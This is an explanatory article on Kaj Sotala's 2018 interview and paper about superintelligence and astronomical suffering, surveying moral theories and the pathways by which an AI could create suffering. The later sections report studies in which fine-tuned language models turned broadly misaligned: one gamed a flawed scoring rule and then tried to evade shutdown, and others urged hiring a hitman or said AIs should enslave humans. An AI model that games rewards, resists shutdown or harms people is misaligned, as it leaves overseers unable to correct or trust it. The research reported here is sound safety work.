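# Kaj Sotala's 2018 interview on superintelligence and the risk of astronomical suffering

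## The interview and its definition of a suffering risk

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of severe suffering on a scale far beyond all that people and animals have suffered on Earth so far. The concept belongs to the study of the very long-term future. Most writers on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) had treated human extinction as the worst case. A smaller group of researchers asked whether some futures might be worse than extinction because they would contain enormous numbers of minds, many of them living in misery.

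Kaj Sotala, one of those researchers, explained the idea to interviewer Lucas Perry in *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), a podcast episode of about 75 minutes. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change, released it on 14 June 2018. It was the second episode in a series on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals and behaviour fit human values or intentions.

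Sotala told Perry that he came to the subject in high school, first through the Wikipedia article on the technological singularity (roughly, the idea that machine intelligence could set off runaway technological change) and then by reading Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. He worked for a while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, and wrote papers with Stuart Armstrong on how people predict the arrival of AI. When the institute turned towards mathematical research, which Sotala said "wasn't exactly my strength", he left and finished a master's degree in computer science. The Foundational Research Institute had noticed his writing and contacted him, and by 2018 he was an associate researcher there.

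The Foundational Research Institute was the research arm of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a German-speaking branch of the movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited resources. Its tagline was "We explain how humanity can best reduce suffering." Perry asked whether the institute had taken up s-risks because others neglected them. Sotala did not think anyone had decided for exactly that reason, but he agreed that neglect was a factor, since "basically no one else seems to be looking at suffering risks". The institute later moved to London and changed its name. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) announced the new name on 6 March, explaining that the old one had come to seem "confusing and grandiose" for a small research group.

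The interview follows, nearly step by step, the argument of *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, a 2017 paper in the journal *Informatica* by Sotala and Lukas Gloor, his colleague at the institute. They argue that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, might cause astronomical suffering but might also be the best means of preventing it.

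Both halves depend on how much control such a system could gain. Sotala mentioned the singleton, philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could prevent almost any outcome it wanted to, and no rival would be strong enough to overrule it. A world government could be a singleton, and so could a world in which everybody had come to hold the same values and goals. Sotala and Gloor thought neither was likely to happen soon, which is partly why they wrote about superintelligence and not about singletons in general.

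### Severity past "terminal"

The definition of a suffering risk builds on Bostrom's definition of an existential risk. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He classified risks by their scope and intensity. Scope is whether a risk affects one person, a local group or all of humankind. Intensity is whether the harm is endurable, meaning that people can recover from it or find ways to live with it, or terminal, meaning that it kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. The theft of a car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal.

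Sotala and Gloor left out the local row and added a column for a severity one step worse than terminal, which they call hellish:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal | Hellish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Extinction | A hellscape across the whole civilization |
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death | Long torture, then death |

Bostrom had already put the word "hellish" on a 2013 version of his chart, as Sotala and Gloor point out, but he listed no concrete outcome under it. Perry's introduction to the episode also builds on Bostrom's chart, but uses a slightly different version whose widest scope is "transgenerational", meaning every generation still to come. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, traces that version to a book Bostrom co-edited in 2008.

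Sotala and Gloor support the extra column by starting with individual lives. They cite a survey by Rubin, Buehler and Halpern in which a majority of seriously ill hospital patients rated some conditions as worse than death, including incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed. These patients were judging conditions they had not yet experienced, and people often adapt to what they dreaded. So Sotala and Gloor add that several countries allow voluntary euthanasia and that some people choose it. This is better evidence because those people are living with the condition they are judging.

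This settles the personal row more firmly than the global one. A patient can judge whether her own life is worth continuing, but a civilization consists of many people with different lives, so calling its fate worse than extinction requires some way of adding those lives up. In 2002, Bostrom already counted a lifetime prison sentence and permanent enslavement as "terminal" harms alongside death. Some of what Sotala and Gloor call hellish was therefore already on the grid, in the same cell as a painless end, and the new column separates the two.

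### How much is astronomical?

Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk as one where the bad outcome would bring about "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", vastly exceeding all the suffering in Earth's history, including suffering from natural causes, atrocities and abuse. In the interview, Sotala explained the concern by saying that people look at the Holocaust and feel that nothing so bad must ever happen again. If humanity spreads into space and present trends continue, he saw no obvious reason why such events would not repeat "over and over again".

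Future populations could be large enough for suffering to reach this bar. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds, and they write that humanity could eventually colonize tens of millions of galaxies. If one in a billion of the minds around one star lived in torment, that would be 10^16 minds, more than a million times the number of humans alive today.

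For the number of galaxies, they cite *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which gives larger figures than theirs. Armstrong and Sandberg imagined small self-copying probes, launched with energy collected from the sun, and calculated how many galaxies these could reach before the expansion of the universe carried the rest too far away. Probes launched at half the speed of light could reach about 116 million galaxies, and probes launched at 99 per cent of it about 4.1 billion. The difference hardly matters to the argument. Bostrom's 10^25 minds per star, however, are minds running on computers, since no planet could feed that many bodies. If software cannot be conscious, the largest figures no longer hold, although a biological civilization spread over millions of galaxies could still meet the threshold.

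### Counting lives

Sotala and Gloor use a deliberately crude score to compare a future full of suffering with extinction. A life filled mostly with happiness counts +1, a life filled mostly with suffering counts −1, and a person who never exists counts 0. An extinct world therefore scores 0. If lives filled mostly with suffering outnumber lives filled mostly with happiness at some point in time, the world scores below 0, and Sotala and Gloor call this a net suffering outcome.

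Such a period might still pass, and an optimist could accept it for the sake of better ones to follow. Sotala and Gloor therefore define a worse case, the pan-generational net suffering outcome, in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones among everyone who will ever live.

In an invented example, one era has 4 billion happy lives and 6 billion unhappy ones. Its score is 4 − 6 = −2 billion, a net suffering outcome. A later era has 20 billion happy lives and 5 billion unhappy ones, for a score of +15 billion. If history consists of these two eras, the total is +13 billion, so the outcome is not pan-generational. If the later era never arrives, the total stays at −2 billion and the outcome is pan-generational. People living in the first era could not tell which history they were in, because that depends on people not yet born.

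The definition of a net suffering outcome sets no minimum size, so ten villagers, six of them miserable, would meet its wording. The size requirement has to come from the definition of a suffering risk (s-risk) itself. Even the 6 billion unhappy lives in the example would hardly outweigh everything that humans and animals have suffered in Earth's history, so that era, though bad, would probably not amount to an s-risk.

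In the astronomical suffering outcome, only a fraction of the population suffers terribly at some point, but the population is so large that this fraction alone accounts for more suffering than the whole of Earth's past. Sotala's illustration was one galaxy of people in terrible pain and 500 galaxies of happy people. If each galaxy holds the same number of people, the score is +499 galaxies' worth of lives, a very good result by the simple count. Sotala granted that this future would not be worse than extinction under some value systems, but he still thought it would be very much worth avoiding under probably all of them.

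One future can belong to all three categories. Sotala and Gloor also mention a possible fourth, astronomical suffering summed over all generations, but consider three enough for their purposes.

The scoring leaves out intensity and duration. Someone mildly discontented for a lifetime and someone under torture both count as −1, and a mind that suffers for ten thousand years counts the same as one that suffers for a week. Accounting for these differences can change whether the total is positive or negative. Suppose nine people are mildly happy and one is in agony for equally long. The count gives 9 − 1 = +8. If each mildly happy life is instead rated +1 and the agony −20, the sum is 9 − 20 = −11. The figure of 20 is not from the paper, and a different figure would give a different sum. Sotala called the scheme a "very simplified moral system". It is enough to show that a future can fall below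 zero, but not how far below, which is most of what one wants to know about the galaxy in pain.

### A kind of existential risk?

Perry asked whether suffering risks are a subset of existential risks. Sotala said it depends on how one reads Bostrom's phrase about permanently and drastically curtailing our potential, which he found a little vague. If humanity's potential is a civilization of happy people in which nobody needs to suffer, then s-risks are a subset. He thought this was most obvious for net suffering outcomes, since a world where most people suffer is clearly not our full potential. He was less sure about outcomes where only a small fraction suffers. These might be closer to what the literature calls catastrophic risks, which usually kill a few million people, though he added that such outcomes would be worse than that.

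His answer for net suffering outcomes needs a qualification, because Bostrom's definition of an existential risk includes the word "permanently". In the example above, the bad era ends, and history as a whole contains much more happiness than suffering. Bostrom's own paper similarly classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as an endurable risk, though a horrible one, because humanity could eventually recover. Pan-generational outcomes fit his definition much better than temporary ones do.

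The *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, published in 2023 by the same institute, the Center on Long-Term Risk, defines the term differently. It adopts David Althaus and Gloor's phrase "suffering in cosmically significant amounts" and measures significance against the long-term future as a whole, whereas Sotala and Gloor had used Earth's past. It also specifies that the suffering is intense and involuntary. Sotala's one galaxy in 501 far exceeds the 2017 threshold. Whether it is significant relative to everything else in that future is debatable, and if there were hundreds of millions of happy galaxies, it might well not be. The newer definition reserves the term for larger disasters, but nobody can state its threshold without first estimating the size of the future.

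### When a risk merits work

Sotala told Perry that a risk merits work only if its outcome is severe enough, it is reasonably probable, and there is some way to reduce its probability or severity.

Perry gave an example of failure on each count. The death of the universe is certain and total, but if we can do nothing about it, working on it is pointless. If a stranger in the street threatens to simulate 10^40 suffering minds unless he is given a million dollars, the threatened outcome is appalling but far too improbable to act on. Losing a hair next week is very likely but does not matter.

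The stranger's example is awkward for Sotala because critics could say that s-risk research resembles the threat, with a vast number of victims making up for a tiny probability. But Sotala and Gloor rely on the probability condition to distinguish the two, and write that there is little reason to care about suffering outcomes if these seem exceedingly unlikely. They claim that s-risks meet all three conditions and that work against them is comparable in importance to work against extinction. They start with severity, where a count of +1 and −1 is not enough because moral views disagree about how much suffering any amount of happiness can make up for.

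## Why different moral views would want to prevent it

Sotala and Gloor expect nearly every plausible moral view to favour preventing suffering risks. A view only has to treat suffering as bad to do so. Whether astronomical suffering would be worse than extinction depends on the view and on the type of outcome.

### Happiness, preferences and rights

Classical utilitarians judge a world by its happiness minus its suffering and give the two equal weight, so 10^20 miserable lives are as bad as 10^20 happy lives are good. They would prefer no suffering, but they can accept a great deal of it if it allows even more happiness. They therefore would not normally consider a future with one galaxy in pain and 500 happy ones worse than extinction.

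In the Future of Life Institute interview, Sotala said that classical utilitarians would rank net suffering outcomes below extinction. A year earlier, he and Gloor had written that utilitarians might accept such an outcome for the sake of a happier future, and would reject only the pan-generational kind "under all circumstances". The earlier version is better, since a utilitarian judges history as a whole, but still a little too strong, because counting lives ignores how good or bad each one is. If six people in every ten have slightly bad lives (−1 each) and four have wonderful ones (+10 each), the unhappy will always outnumber the happy, but the total is +34 for every ten people.

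Many other theories also add up good and bad across people, but count satisfied preferences or human flourishing instead of pleasure. Sotala pointed out that people trapped in terrible suffering are probably not getting what they want. A hellish future would therefore lack what these theories value, but that only reduces its value to zero. To rank it below extinction, one must also count frustrated preferences or ruined lives as bad in themselves. Someone who does this and weighs good and bad equally reaches roughly the same conclusion as a classical utilitarian, that only pan-generational outcomes are reliably worse than extinction.

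Some preference views are much more pessimistic. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Metaethics of Joy, Suffering, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a later episode of Perry's series, Brian Tomasik of the Foundational Research Institute compared a preference to a debt. On this view, having a preference is bad, and fulfilling it only clears the debt. No life can have positive value, so all three outcome types are worse than an empty universe, as is almost any ordinary future.

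Rights-based views, which do not depend on totals, give a strong reason not to bring about any of the three outcomes. Sotala and Gloor suggest that people, and perhaps animals, may have a right not to suffer needlessly, and that a mind with no way out of its misery has lost any meaningful autonomy. These views do not clearly rank the three outcomes against extinction, because rights concern what people may do to one another. Killing everyone would also violate rights, but extinction because nobody wanted children might not.

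### Four reasons to put suffering first

Sotala and Gloor list four intuitions that would lead someone to give suffering extra weight. Sotala told Perry that "a lot of reasonable people" disagree with them. He claimed only that many people find them plausible and that they fit into many moral theories.

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. In Sotala's example, they would rather give five points of extra happiness to someone living in hellish conditions than to someone well off. If this priority is strong enough, helping even one galaxy in pain would come before improving the other 500.

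However, the intuition may be about helping the worst off rather than about suffering itself. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord asks whether you would rather spare a very happy person some minor suffering or give some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. Anyone who chooses the second cares more about the worst off than about suffering as such. Ord thinks prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off, is also flawed, but much more plausible than a special rule for suffering. The difference matters little for s-risks, since the people in torment would also be the worst off.

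**Making people happy, not making happy people.** On this view, if you can either help a million people who are in pain or create ten million new happy people, you should help the million. Nobody is harmed by never existing, so the possibility of astronomical numbers of happy lives carries little weight, but the possibility of astronomical numbers of miserable lives still matters.

It is surprisingly hard to turn this into a theory. In *Population axiology* (2017), Hilary Greaves states the underlying principle that adding a person, without affecting anyone else's well-being, makes the world neither better nor worse. But if adding Ann leaves the world exactly as good as before whether her life is decent or wonderful, then the world where her life is wonderful is no better than the one where it is decent, although it is better for Ann and worse for nobody. If the principle applied to every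 possible life, it would also be neutral to create someone who will only be tortured. People worried about s-risks want the opposite conclusion, so they need a principle that treats happy and miserable lives differently.

Sotala and Gloor acknowledge the difficulty, quoting Greaves's view that an acceptable theory of this kind is remarkably hard to formulate. The philosophers David Benatar and Christoph Fehige avoid the problem, but only by holding that a new life is neutral at best, and neutral only if it contains no suffering or frustrated preferences. The alternative view that more total well-being is always better implies that for any happy world, there is a better one in which a vast population has lives barely worth living. Greaves concludes that accepting any theory about the value of different populations means giving up some compelling intuition.

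**Torture-level suffering cannot be outweighed.** Sotala quoted David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, as saying that no amount of fun could justify the horrors of Auschwitz. If that is right, an outcome with astronomical suffering is worse than extinction, no matter how much happiness exists elsewhere.

Ord's main objection starts with a long series of pains, from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely milder than the one before. If each is only finitely many times worse than the next, then agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick. Since a happy year can outweigh a pinprick, enough happy years can outweigh the agony, unless the series has a strange jump in it or there is a limit on how much good happiness can do.

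The Swedish philosopher Simon Knutsson (2016) replied that the boundary could be vague, just as some men are bald even though nobody can name the hair whose loss makes a man bald. He also suggested that the value of happiness might have a ceiling. If all possible happiness is worth at most a million units, it cannot make up for suffering that counts for two million. Both replies are coherent, but the drawback of a ceiling is that beyond some point a far larger and happier civilization would hardly be better than a smaller one.

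Ord calls views of this family a "non-starter" in mainstream philosophy. Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that the torture view is harder to escape than that suggests. He starts from two claims that many people would accept:

- Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- However many wonderful lives we add to the world, adding enough lives that are only just not worth living alongside them makes it worse overall.

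The second claim implies that, however many wonderful lives there are, enough slightly bad lives outweigh them. The first implies that ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones. So ten billion tortured lives outweigh any number of wonderful lives. Mogensen assumes that "at least as good as" is transitive and that unaffected people make no difference to the ranking. If any two populations can also be compared, he can reduce the ten billion to one. He does not insist on the conclusion, but anyone who rejects it has to reject one of the claims or assumptions, for instance by accepting that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of torture.

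**Happiness as the absence of suffering.** Epicureans and Buddhists have long held that the best state is one in which nothing is wrong. Gloor's examples of things that can be wrong include thirst, itches, boredom and tight shoes. On this view, pleasure makes us forget such discomforts for a while, and we mistake the relief for something good in itself. Someone absorbed in music who doesn't want anything to change is already as happy as possible. The view implies that a perfect utopia is no better than an empty universe, and that all three outcome types are worse than extinction.

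Ord asks us to imagine a joyful world without suffering, whose people are about to lose nearly everything except muzak and potatoes. If they would not suffer from the change, someone who cares only about suffering has no reason to prevent it. Ord finds this indifference "devastatingly callous". Knutsson holds that there are no positive experiences, and in *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson 2019) he defends this view by introspection. He says that even at the high points of his life, he has mainly felt relief. He admits that other people describe their experiences differently and that he is unsure what more can be said. This is weak support for a claim about everyone's mind, and of the four intuitions, this one should carry the least weight with someone who does not already share it.

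### Would these views welcome extinction?

In 1958, R. N. Smart objected to negative utilitarianism, the view that we should simply minimize suffering. He argued that a strict negative utilitarian ought to destroy the world if she could, since nobody would then be left to suffer.

Knutsson replies that classical utilitarians have the same problem, since their view implies that it would be right to painlessly kill everybody and replace them with slightly happier beings. He adds practical reasons against trying to end humanity. Wild animals would go on suffering, another civilization might evolve and spread through space, and an attempt that used AI could fill the universe with suffering minds. People who want to reduce suffering also achieve more by cooperating with others, nearly all of whom want humanity to survive. The comparison with classical utilitarianism is fair, but it will not reassure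 someone who rejects both views because they permit killing. The practical reasons hold only as long as the facts favour survival.

People with less extreme views have better answers. A person who thinks we have no duty to create happy people can still think it terrible to kill those who exist. Mogensen notes that his conclusion concerns only which populations are better, so we might have other reasons to preserve humanity. Even so, he regards the conclusion's apparent support for extinction as its greatest drawback.

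### Switching on an unproven AI

Sotala gave Perry a case in which trying to prevent extinction could risk astronomical suffering. Some threat other than AI is about to kill everyone, and an advanced AI might prevent it, but nobody knows whether the AI has the right values. Sotala said that switching it on might be a bad idea if there were a sizable chance of it causing astronomical suffering, even though one could argue that we might as well try because we will all die otherwise.

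Suppose, using invented numbers, that switching the AI on gives a 60 per cent chance of a good future (+1), a 37 per cent chance of extinction (0) and a 3 per cent chance of a hellish future (−1), while leaving it off means certain extinction (0). If suffering and happiness count equally, switching it on is worth 0.60 − 0.03 = +0.57. If suffering counts *w* times as much as happiness, the value is 0.60 − 0.03*w*, which reaches zero at *w* = 20. Someone who gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness would therefore still switch the AI on, but anyone who gives it more than 20 times the weight would leave it off and accept extinction.

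Ord doubts that such weights mean anything, because happiness and suffering have no natural common unit. If we measure both by their moral importance, a unit of one matters as much as a unit of the other by definition. If we measure them by how much they contribute to a person's well-being, a heavier weight on suffering can forbid trades that would benefit everyone, such as accepting 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness. The pseudonymous writer Benthamite proposes a physical unit, based on comparing the happiest and most miserable brains that could be built from the same number of particles. Knutsson replies that classical utilitarians need a common scale just as much, because they also weigh happiness against suffering, even though they weigh them equally.

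The value someone places on new lives can matter even more than the weight they give suffering. Someone who sees no value in creating happy people might value the good future only for what it does for people alive today, say at a thousandth of the original +1. She would still count the hellish future as −1, because she thinks creating miserable people is bad. For her, switching on the AI is worth 0.0006 − 0.03, which is negative even though she gives happiness and suffering equal weight.

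### Acting together without agreeing

Sotala was "pretty skeptical" that anyone could resolve ethics in a way that satisfied everybody. He suspected that many moral disagreements stem from intuitions shaped by genes or upbringing, with no fact to settle them. He therefore hoped that people with different values would look for measures they could all support, which would lower the risk of extinction or the risk of astronomical suffering without raising the other, or lower both.

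Even in the AI case, a safeguard would help if people started on it early enough. If it cut the chance of a hellish future from 3 to 1 per cent, and the AI simply failed to save us in the other 2 per cent, the break-even weight would rise from 20 to 60. Many people who had opposed switching the AI on would now agree to it. But people who all want the safeguard may still disagree about how much priority it deserves. To a classical utilitarian, turning the original 3 per cent into extinction is worth only 0.03, while turning the 37 per cent chance of extinction into a good future is worth 0.37. She would welcome the safeguard but might still spend her own money elsewhere. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that avoiding the worst cases may be a top priority even for optimists, but for her that depends on how bad those cases are and how cheaply she can prevent them.

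When no joint measure is left, the proposal gives no answer. Perry remarked that trade-offs are the hard part, and Sotala simply agreed. One alternative is to weight each moral theory by how likely it is to be true, but this is not neutral. Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (2017) that as the number of lives grows, this method increasingly favours the total view, on which more total well-being is always better, and its close variants. This happens even for someone who thinks those views are unlikely to be true. People who put suffering first would have little reason to accept this method as a fair compromise.

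Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. Sotala and Gloor do not reject it, since a hellish future can count as an existential catastrophe, but they warn that people tend to think only of extinction and forget that some futures are worse. The rule also doesn't distinguish extinction from those worse futures. In the AI case, following it would mean switching the AI on even if the other 40 per cent were all hellish futures, because a 60 per cent chance of an OK outcome is better than none.

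Maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case, recommends leaving the AI off. Bostrom had dismissed maximin because he thought extinction was always the worst case, so we might as well start partying. Sotala and Gloor answer that extinction is not the worst case, and that maximin correctly tells us to avoid hellish futures. They add that it may not differ much from maxipok, although the two rules give opposite answers in Sotala's example. Maximin also ignores probability, so it would have us accept certain extinction to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of hell.

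## How a superintelligence could cause it, and how likely that is

Astronomical suffering could happen without a superintelligence. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Sotala first considered a future in which no single AI runs the world, and he extrapolated from history. Better ships made the transatlantic slave trade possible, and traders shipped close to 12 million Africans into slavery. Industrial farming keeps animals in terrible conditions, and according to figures Sotala and Gloor cite, people slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food in 2012. Sotala thought humanity might already cause more suffering than happiness because of farmed animals, though he called this controversial. He saw no consistent trend towards less suffering as technology improves.

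The historical record is more mixed than that. The Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide notes that human health and life satisfaction have risen and that people have come to care about more kinds of beings. History supports the narrower claim that a new technology can multiply suffering enormously when its victims have no say in how people use it.

### Suffering that nobody wants

Sotala's rule of thumb was that a future will contain less suffering if its incentives happen to favour actions that prevent it, and a lot if powerful agents benefit from actions that cause it. Slave traders and farmers, for example, caused suffering mostly because they wanted cheap labour and cheap meat. Evolution is the extreme case, since it has produced vast amounts of suffering without any intent.

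Competition can have the same effect even among people who mean well. Bostrom imagines an economy of uploads, human brains copied into software, that work without pause. Nobody knows whether happy uploads would be the most productive. If anxious ones worked harder, companies that insisted on happy staff would lose to those that didn't, even if every owner disliked the result. The economist Robin Hanson expects uploads to be mostly happy, but Sotala and Gloor point out that his forecast depends on profit and well-being happening to coincide.

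Ben West also expected a bad future until an acquaintance changed his mind in 2014. In *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, West (2017) argues that people are generally "not evil, just lazy" and cause suffering only when it saves them effort. The most efficient solutions don't seem to involve suffering, so better technology should lead people away from it. Machines have already reduced the demand for forced labour. Similarly, if meat grown from cells became cheaper than meat from animals, factory farms could close even if people were no kinder.

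West's argument depends on its claim about efficiency. Factory farming has been the efficient solution for decades, and nobody knows how many future problems will resemble it. The argument also fails where people enjoy cruelty itself. Players of today's computer games kill thousands of simulated opponents, and if future players wanted opponents with real feelings, the victims could greatly outnumber the players. West accepts that his argument does not rule out massive future suffering.

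Carl Shulman, a researcher who also writes about the long-term future, made a different optimistic argument in a 2012 blog post. Advanced civilizations might use some of their resources to run computers that produce as much pleasure or suffering as possible per unit of energy. That pleasure or suffering could be intense enough to outweigh all ordinary experience. If both take the same energy to produce, even a weak preference for kindness would lead to more happiness than suffering overall.

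Suppose, using invented numbers, that a civilization uses 1 per cent of its resources for optimized pleasure, 0.5 per cent for optimized suffering and the rest for ordinary, slightly unhappy minds. Each per cent counts as +1,000 if used for optimized pleasure, −1,000 for optimized suffering and −1 for ordinary minds. The total is 1,000 − 500 − 98.5 = +401.5. Knutsson disputes the symmetry between pleasure and pain. If the same energy could produce twice as much suffering as pleasure, the total would be 1,000 − 1,000 − 98.5 = −98.5. Shulman's argument is only about the balance. If the civilization is large, even the positive total includes an astronomical suffering outcome, because half a per cent of its resources goes to torment.

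### What an AI might build

Human civilization includes people who object to cruelty, some of whom work hard to reform factory farms. Sotala worried that a superintelligence without anything like empathy could run the world with no such opposition. He and Gloor describe three things such a superintelligence might create.

Suffering subroutines are worker programs, or parts of a larger AI system, that suffer while doing their jobs. Suppose an AI wants to build as many telescopes as possible and needs workers, perhaps robots or programs that plan and make repairs. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and Sotala and Gloor think it might be the simplest way to do so. If pain is also the most resource-efficient way to make workers avoid mistakes, an AI that doesn't care about suffering will build workers that feel it.

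These workers might have little happiness to make up for it. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson suggests that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as fleeing from danger, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships over time. An AI that needs obedient workers may have no use for workers who develop themselves, so it might make them feel fear but not joy.

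The danger disappears if worker programs can't suffer, or if ones that feel no pain can do the job just as efficiently. Evolution produced pain, but this is weak evidence about the best design, because evolution can only modify existing animals, while a superintelligence could start afresh. West's claim about efficiency is also relevant, since even an indifferent AI would avoid creating suffering if suffering were wasteful.

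In mind crime, the AI harms conscious minds inside its own computations, often to gain information. It might simulate people to study their psychology and then delete them. It might also rerun the evolution of life to estimate how often intelligent species arise, with generations of simulated animals starving and eating one another. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that the detail that makes a simulation useful for planning might also make its inhabitants conscious. The AI would have no reason to include that detail if a rough model gave equally good answers, but removing the pain from a detailed simulation could spoil the results.

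In a flawed realization, an AI with mostly human values but also a disastrous error tries to build a utopia and makes the people who live there suffer. Sotala and Gloor note that some Victorians opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper sexual dreams. An AI that gave too much weight to values like this could fill galaxies with avoidable pain and count the result as a success. The outcome could be much worse than one shaped by completely alien goals, because an AI whose goal is a flourishing civilization will fill the universe with minds, while one whose goal is making paperclips may need very few. The error would do less harm if the AI gave enough weight to avoiding suffering, whatever else it valued.

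### Why an AI would allow it

An AI might cause any of this just by being indifferent to suffering, or by caring only about humans or minds like ours. The second kind of AI could look like a success, with people living well and not seeing the programs that suffered to make this possible.

A third possibility, which Sotala left out of the interview, is a classical utilitarian AI that refuses to compromise with other moral views. Bostrom estimates that 10^14 potential lives are lost for each second that space colonization is delayed. A day has 86,400 seconds, so if designing workers that feel no pain took one extra day, about 8.6 × 10^18 lives would be lost. The AI would therefore rather create 10^18 suffering workers than wait. This case is harder to dismiss as a programming mistake because many people hold the moral theory the AI would be acting on. The AI would not do this if it respected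 the views of people who put preventing suffering first, or if it had a quick way to make workers that feel no pain.

Extortion requires a second powerful agent. Two projects might reach superintelligence at about the same time, or an AI might expand into space and meet another. If only one of them cares about suffering, the other can create minds and torture them until it gets what it wants. The threat works because the target cares about suffering, so it would be useless against an AI that doesn't care or that reliably refuses to give in. The Center on Long-Term Risk has written that threats against altruistic values "may be among the largest sources of expected suffering".

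In the last pathway, the AI's well-meaning designers respect people's freedom too much. They might tell the AI to give everyone alive a planet or galaxy's worth of computing power, with no rules about its use. If one person in 100,000 wanted to create minds and torture them, a population of 8 billion would include 80,000 such people. Sotala and Gloor think this arrangement would practically guarantee widespread cruelty. It is the easiest pathway to prevent, because the designers would only have to make the AI enforce a ban on torture.

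### From by-products to cruelty

Perry suggested that slavery and factory farming came from apathy and moral blind spots, and that a superintelligence was similarly unlikely to cause astronomical suffering out of malevolence. Sotala answered "Right" and then described the danger of processes that involve no malevolence, including some whose participants care about preventing suffering.

Later, however, he discussed three ways that suffering could be created on purpose: extortion, sadistic people with vast computing power, and an AI that had learned to value suffering. Since he did not rule out deliberate harm, his agreement with Perry is best read as a view about the most likely motive.

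The Center on Long-Term Risk now gives priority to deliberate harm. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, Taylor describes the center's earlier plans, in which the main concern was suffering that AIs create on purpose during conflicts with one another. The center's *Model Persona Research Agenda* extends this to AIs that want to cause suffering even without a conflict, because they are spiteful, sadistic or eager to punish. West's argument about laziness does not apply to a sadistic AI. An indifferent AI has no reason to create more suffering than its work requires, and will stop if a painless method takes fewer resources, but a sadistic one would look for ways to create more.

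The Center suggests that an AI could become sadistic without anyone intending it. Its explanation concerns language models, AI systems that learn by predicting enormous amounts of human writing. From this writing they pick up personas, which are groups of traits that tend to occur together. Further training brings out a helpful assistant, but strengthening one trait may also strengthen others in the same group, including traits nobody trained for.

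Competition during training might also make an AI spiteful. In a constant-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses, so hurting an opponent is the same as helping yourself. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* reports unpublished work on whether AIs trained on such games become spiteful elsewhere, but gives no results.

### The insecure code experiments

The best evidence that an AI can develop malicious traits that nobody intended comes from Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They gave GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, extra training on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. After this training, the model wrote insecure code in more than 80 per cent of test tasks.

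The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had an ordinary copy of GPT-4o rate the answers for harmfulness. About 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned, including a suggestion that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman and a claim that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 per cent, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

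Models trained on secure code did not develop the problem, and models trained to comply with harmful requests did not either. It also did not appear in models trained on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had asked for it for a purpose such as teaching. Because the code was identical in this last comparison, Betley and colleagues suspect that the problem depends on the perceived intention behind the code. Other researchers have since found a "toxic persona" feature inside a model, which such training strengthens and which then becomes active in unrelated conversations.

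The team also trained GPT-4o on nearly 15,000 number sequences that a model had produced under instructions to be evil. They removed the instructions and kept only the numbers, many of which had bad associations, such as 666. The newly trained model also gave harmful answers, most often when the questions imitated the format of the number task. Sequences produced without the evil instructions had almost no such effect. The effect also appeared in a model that had never had the usual training as an assistant, so assistant training cannot be the sole cause.

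Other training data can have the same effect. In a study listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, Mia Taylor and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to cheat on harmless tasks, such as writing poems that exploit a flawed scoring rule. The model then wrote fantasies about dictatorship and tried to evade shutdown. Anders Cairns Woodruff trained the same model only to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture, and 15.9 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

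These results undermine the idea that an AI will be malicious only if someone wants it to be, but they do not show a model seeking suffering. Betley and colleagues describe the harm as diffuse and without a goal, whereas a sadistic superintelligence would have to pursue suffering consistently over long plans. Most of GPT-4o's answers were still fine, and the researchers acknowledge that their questions may not predict harm in practice. Further training on a small number of good examples also reduces the effect considerably.

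The link to superintelligence is weaker still. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* acknowledges that very intensive training might determine an AI's traits regardless of its starting persona, and that a superintelligence might have personas unlike anything human. The Center calls its approach "a bit of a bet" that the first powerful systems will resemble today's. Still, Betley and colleagues found the effect was strongest in the most capable models they tested, which is some evidence that it won't go away by itself.

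### How likely is it?

The abstract of the 2017 paper calls s-risks "risks of a comparable severity and probability as risks of extinction". In the interview, Sotala said it was "impossible to really give any probability estimates", though he considered an s-risk plausible. When Perry said near the end that the probabilities were comparable, Sotala agreed. Perry then asked whether one could compare them more formally, and Sotala said he knew of nobody who had tried.

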